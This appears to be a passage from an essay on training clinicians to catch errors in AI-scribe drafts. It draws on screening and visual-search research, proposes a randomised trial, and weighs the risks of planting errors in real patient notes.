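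Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, examined whether these results are good enough to judge individual screeners. They recommend combining results over many images and using a large, representative library of threats, because some images are much harder than others. For the same reason, a hospital that planted only a few errors a year would learn little about any one doctor.

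Laboratory studies give a better idea of what practice changes. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had people search X-ray images of bags for knives over five sessions. The participants became better at distinguishing bags with knives from bags without them, rather than just more willing to report a knife. Eye-tracking showed that they had become better at recognising knives they looked at, but no better at directing their eyes to the right place. Performance fell when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives.

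When checking notes, trainees who have practised on wrong doses may be better at finding wrong doses but no better at finding other errors. If practice improves recognition more than searching, it will help least with omissions, because the draft contains nothing to recognise. Teaching trainees to list the important findings before they read, as in the exercise described earlier, is meant to give them a search method as well, but nobody has tested whether it works.

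Practice can also help with rare targets. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people miss targets more often when they are rare, mainly because they become less willing to report one, not because they become worse at seeing it. Several attempts to correct this failed, but interrupting the long stretches of rare targets with short periods of common targets and full feedback worked. Participants then kept a better threshold for reporting targets, even when targets were rare again and feedback had stopped.

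Clinicians could do something similar by checking practice drafts for a few minutes before a clinic, with errors in half of the drafts. This might counteract a habit of approving everything, but it would not give clinicians the knowledge or time they need to find errors. Visual searches also have definite answers, whereas it is not always clear whether something in a note is an error.

### X-ray practice and medical simulation

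A radiology study is closer to medical education. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Model Changes in Serial Learning of Radiological Image Interpretation* (Boutis, Pecaric and colleagues, 2010), 46 people, ranging from medical students to radiologists, classified 234 sets of ankle X-rays as normal or abnormal. After each case, they saw the correct answer, with any abnormality marked, and the radiologist's report. The less experienced participants steadily became better at telling normal from abnormal, while the experts began at a higher level and stayed there.

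The ankle X-ray study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the program. Still, it shows that many short cases with immediate feedback can measurably change sensitivity. A medical school could copy this format by giving students a transcript and a draft note, asking them to mark the errors, and then showing them the answers. An X-ray contains nearly all the evidence its reader needs, but a draft note doesn't show what was left out, so students would need both the transcript and the patient record to practice finding omissions.

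The broadest evidence for deliberate practice in medicine is a meta-analysis of 14 studies with 633 learners, *Does Simulation-Based Medical Education With Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results Than Traditional Clinical Education?* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011). The overall effect was a correlation of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.76) in favour of simulation with deliberate practice, which is very large for research on education.

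Most of the skills in these studies were procedures, such as inserting a catheter or performing keyhole surgery. The teacher can see each step and stop the learner who gets one wrong. The studies also included listening to hearts for abnormal sounds, which is more like checking because the learner has to recognise a fault. None of the studies concerned written notes, so we can't use the size of the effect to predict what a course in checking would achieve.

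The comparison with traditional education is more relevant because most clinicians now learn to check AI drafts through ordinary clinical experience, which lacks feedback. Learners who had structured practice did better than those who relied mainly on ordinary experience.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign residents to different kinds of training, with the same number of hours in each:

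| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| Usual instruction | The vendor's introduction to the scribe, then unrelated teaching |
| Writing | Writing notes unaided from recorded consultations, with feedback from a teacher |
| Checking | Finding planted errors in drafts of the same consultations, with immediate feedback |

The trial needs the writing group because time spent on any documentation might improve checking. It needs the group with usual instruction because residents gain experience during a long trial, and experience alone may protect them from AI errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which an AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation. Physicians' diagnostic accuracy held steady, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Resistance to the wrong advice increased with clinical experience.

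The researchers would first need drafts in which they knew every error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English containing 20 deliberate interpreting errors, and its researchers looked for those errors in notes written by two AI scribes. Researchers running a trial of checking could script consultations in the same way, then plant errors in the drafts and have clinicians agree beforehand which statements were sound.

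One test could have errors in half of its drafts, which would allow a fairly precise estimate of sensitivity. A second test should have realistic error rates and be much less predictable. If 5% of its drafts contained a serious error, close to the rate physicians reported at Davis, a resident who checked 40 drafts would see only two such errors. Groups of 100 residents would each have 200 chances to catch a serious error. That would usually be enough to detect an increase in sensitivity from 50% to 65%, although the trial would need more residents to allow for differences between people and between errors.

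Some kinds of error should appear only in the tests. For example, the checking group might practise on drafts with wrong doses, invented examinations and missing symptoms, but not on drafts that include a treatment the doctor suggested and then retracted. If the group improved only on the errors it had practised, the course would have taught a list of faults that a software update could make obsolete. Testing the group on drafts from a different scribe would similarly show whether its skill extends beyond the material it practised on.

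Residents should take the tests in conditions like those of a clinic, with interruptions and another patient waiting. The researchers could also vary the conditions from draft to draft, allowing two minutes for some and eight for others, and providing the transcript for only half. Adding software flags to a random selection of drafts would show how much the flags help. The trial would then compare training, time, transcript access and software flags by the number of errors that remain. If six more minutes helped residents far more than the course did, a hospital would have reason to pay for more checking time before paying for training.

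Retesting residents after three months and after a year would show whether the skill lasts. The retests should use new drafts, because residents may remember the old ones.

Even a lasting improvement on practice drafts would not prove that patients' notes had become more accurate. With patients' consent, the clinics would keep recordings of a random sample of real consultations from before and after the training. Auditors who did not know which training each resident had received would compare the recording, the draft and the signed note. They could classify and rate the errors as Taylor and colleagues did, and would also count correct statements that the resident had changed to incorrect ones. The researchers should settle the definition of an error before the audit begins, because it can change the results substantially.

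### Planting errors in live work

Hospitals could occasionally plant an error in a real draft, as airports do with images of fake threats in baggage scans. This would measure how clinicians check when they are busy and not thinking about a test. Clinicians would also learn of misses that they would otherwise never discover. The planted errors might also keep them alert as AI scribes improve.

A planted error that the clinician misses could enter the patient's record. In baggage screening, an inserted image of a gun leaves nothing behind in the bag, but a false allergy in a note may affect treatment for years. The software would therefore have to stop each test draft when the clinician tries to sign it, reveal the planted error, restore the original text and ask for a new signature. No colleague, patient or ordering system should have access to the draft before then.

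If 100 clinicians each signed 20 drafts a day and the software planted an error in one draft in 50, there would be 40 planted errors a day. If clinicians missed half of them, the software would have to remove the 20 they missed. If it failed to remove one in 1,000 of those, a planted error would end up in a patient's record about once every 50 working days.

The benefit could be much larger. At the rate physicians reported at Davis, the scribe itself would introduce a serious error in about 106 of those 2,000 daily drafts. If the programme raised the share of these errors that clinicians catch from 50% to 55%, they would catch about five more a day. But nobody knows whether planted errors would have this effect, and a hospital may find it harder to justify harm from an error it planted than from one it failed to prevent.

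Removing a planted error might not undo all its effects. A doctor who reads a false diagnosis of diabetes may order a test before signing the note, or remember the diagnosis later. Clinicians might also start to assume that strange statements were probably planted, or trust the software to catch whatever they miss. Limiting the planted errors to harmless details would reduce the risk to patients but also train clinicians to look for the details that matter least.

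Safer alternatives avoid adding errors to current patients' records. A hospital could place clearly labelled practice drafts about invented patients in a clinician's daily list, though the label would make the clinician more careful than usual. It could also compare a random sample of signed notes with their recordings and show clinicians the errors they missed. This feedback would come later and take an auditor's time, but it would also let the hospital correct the patients' records.
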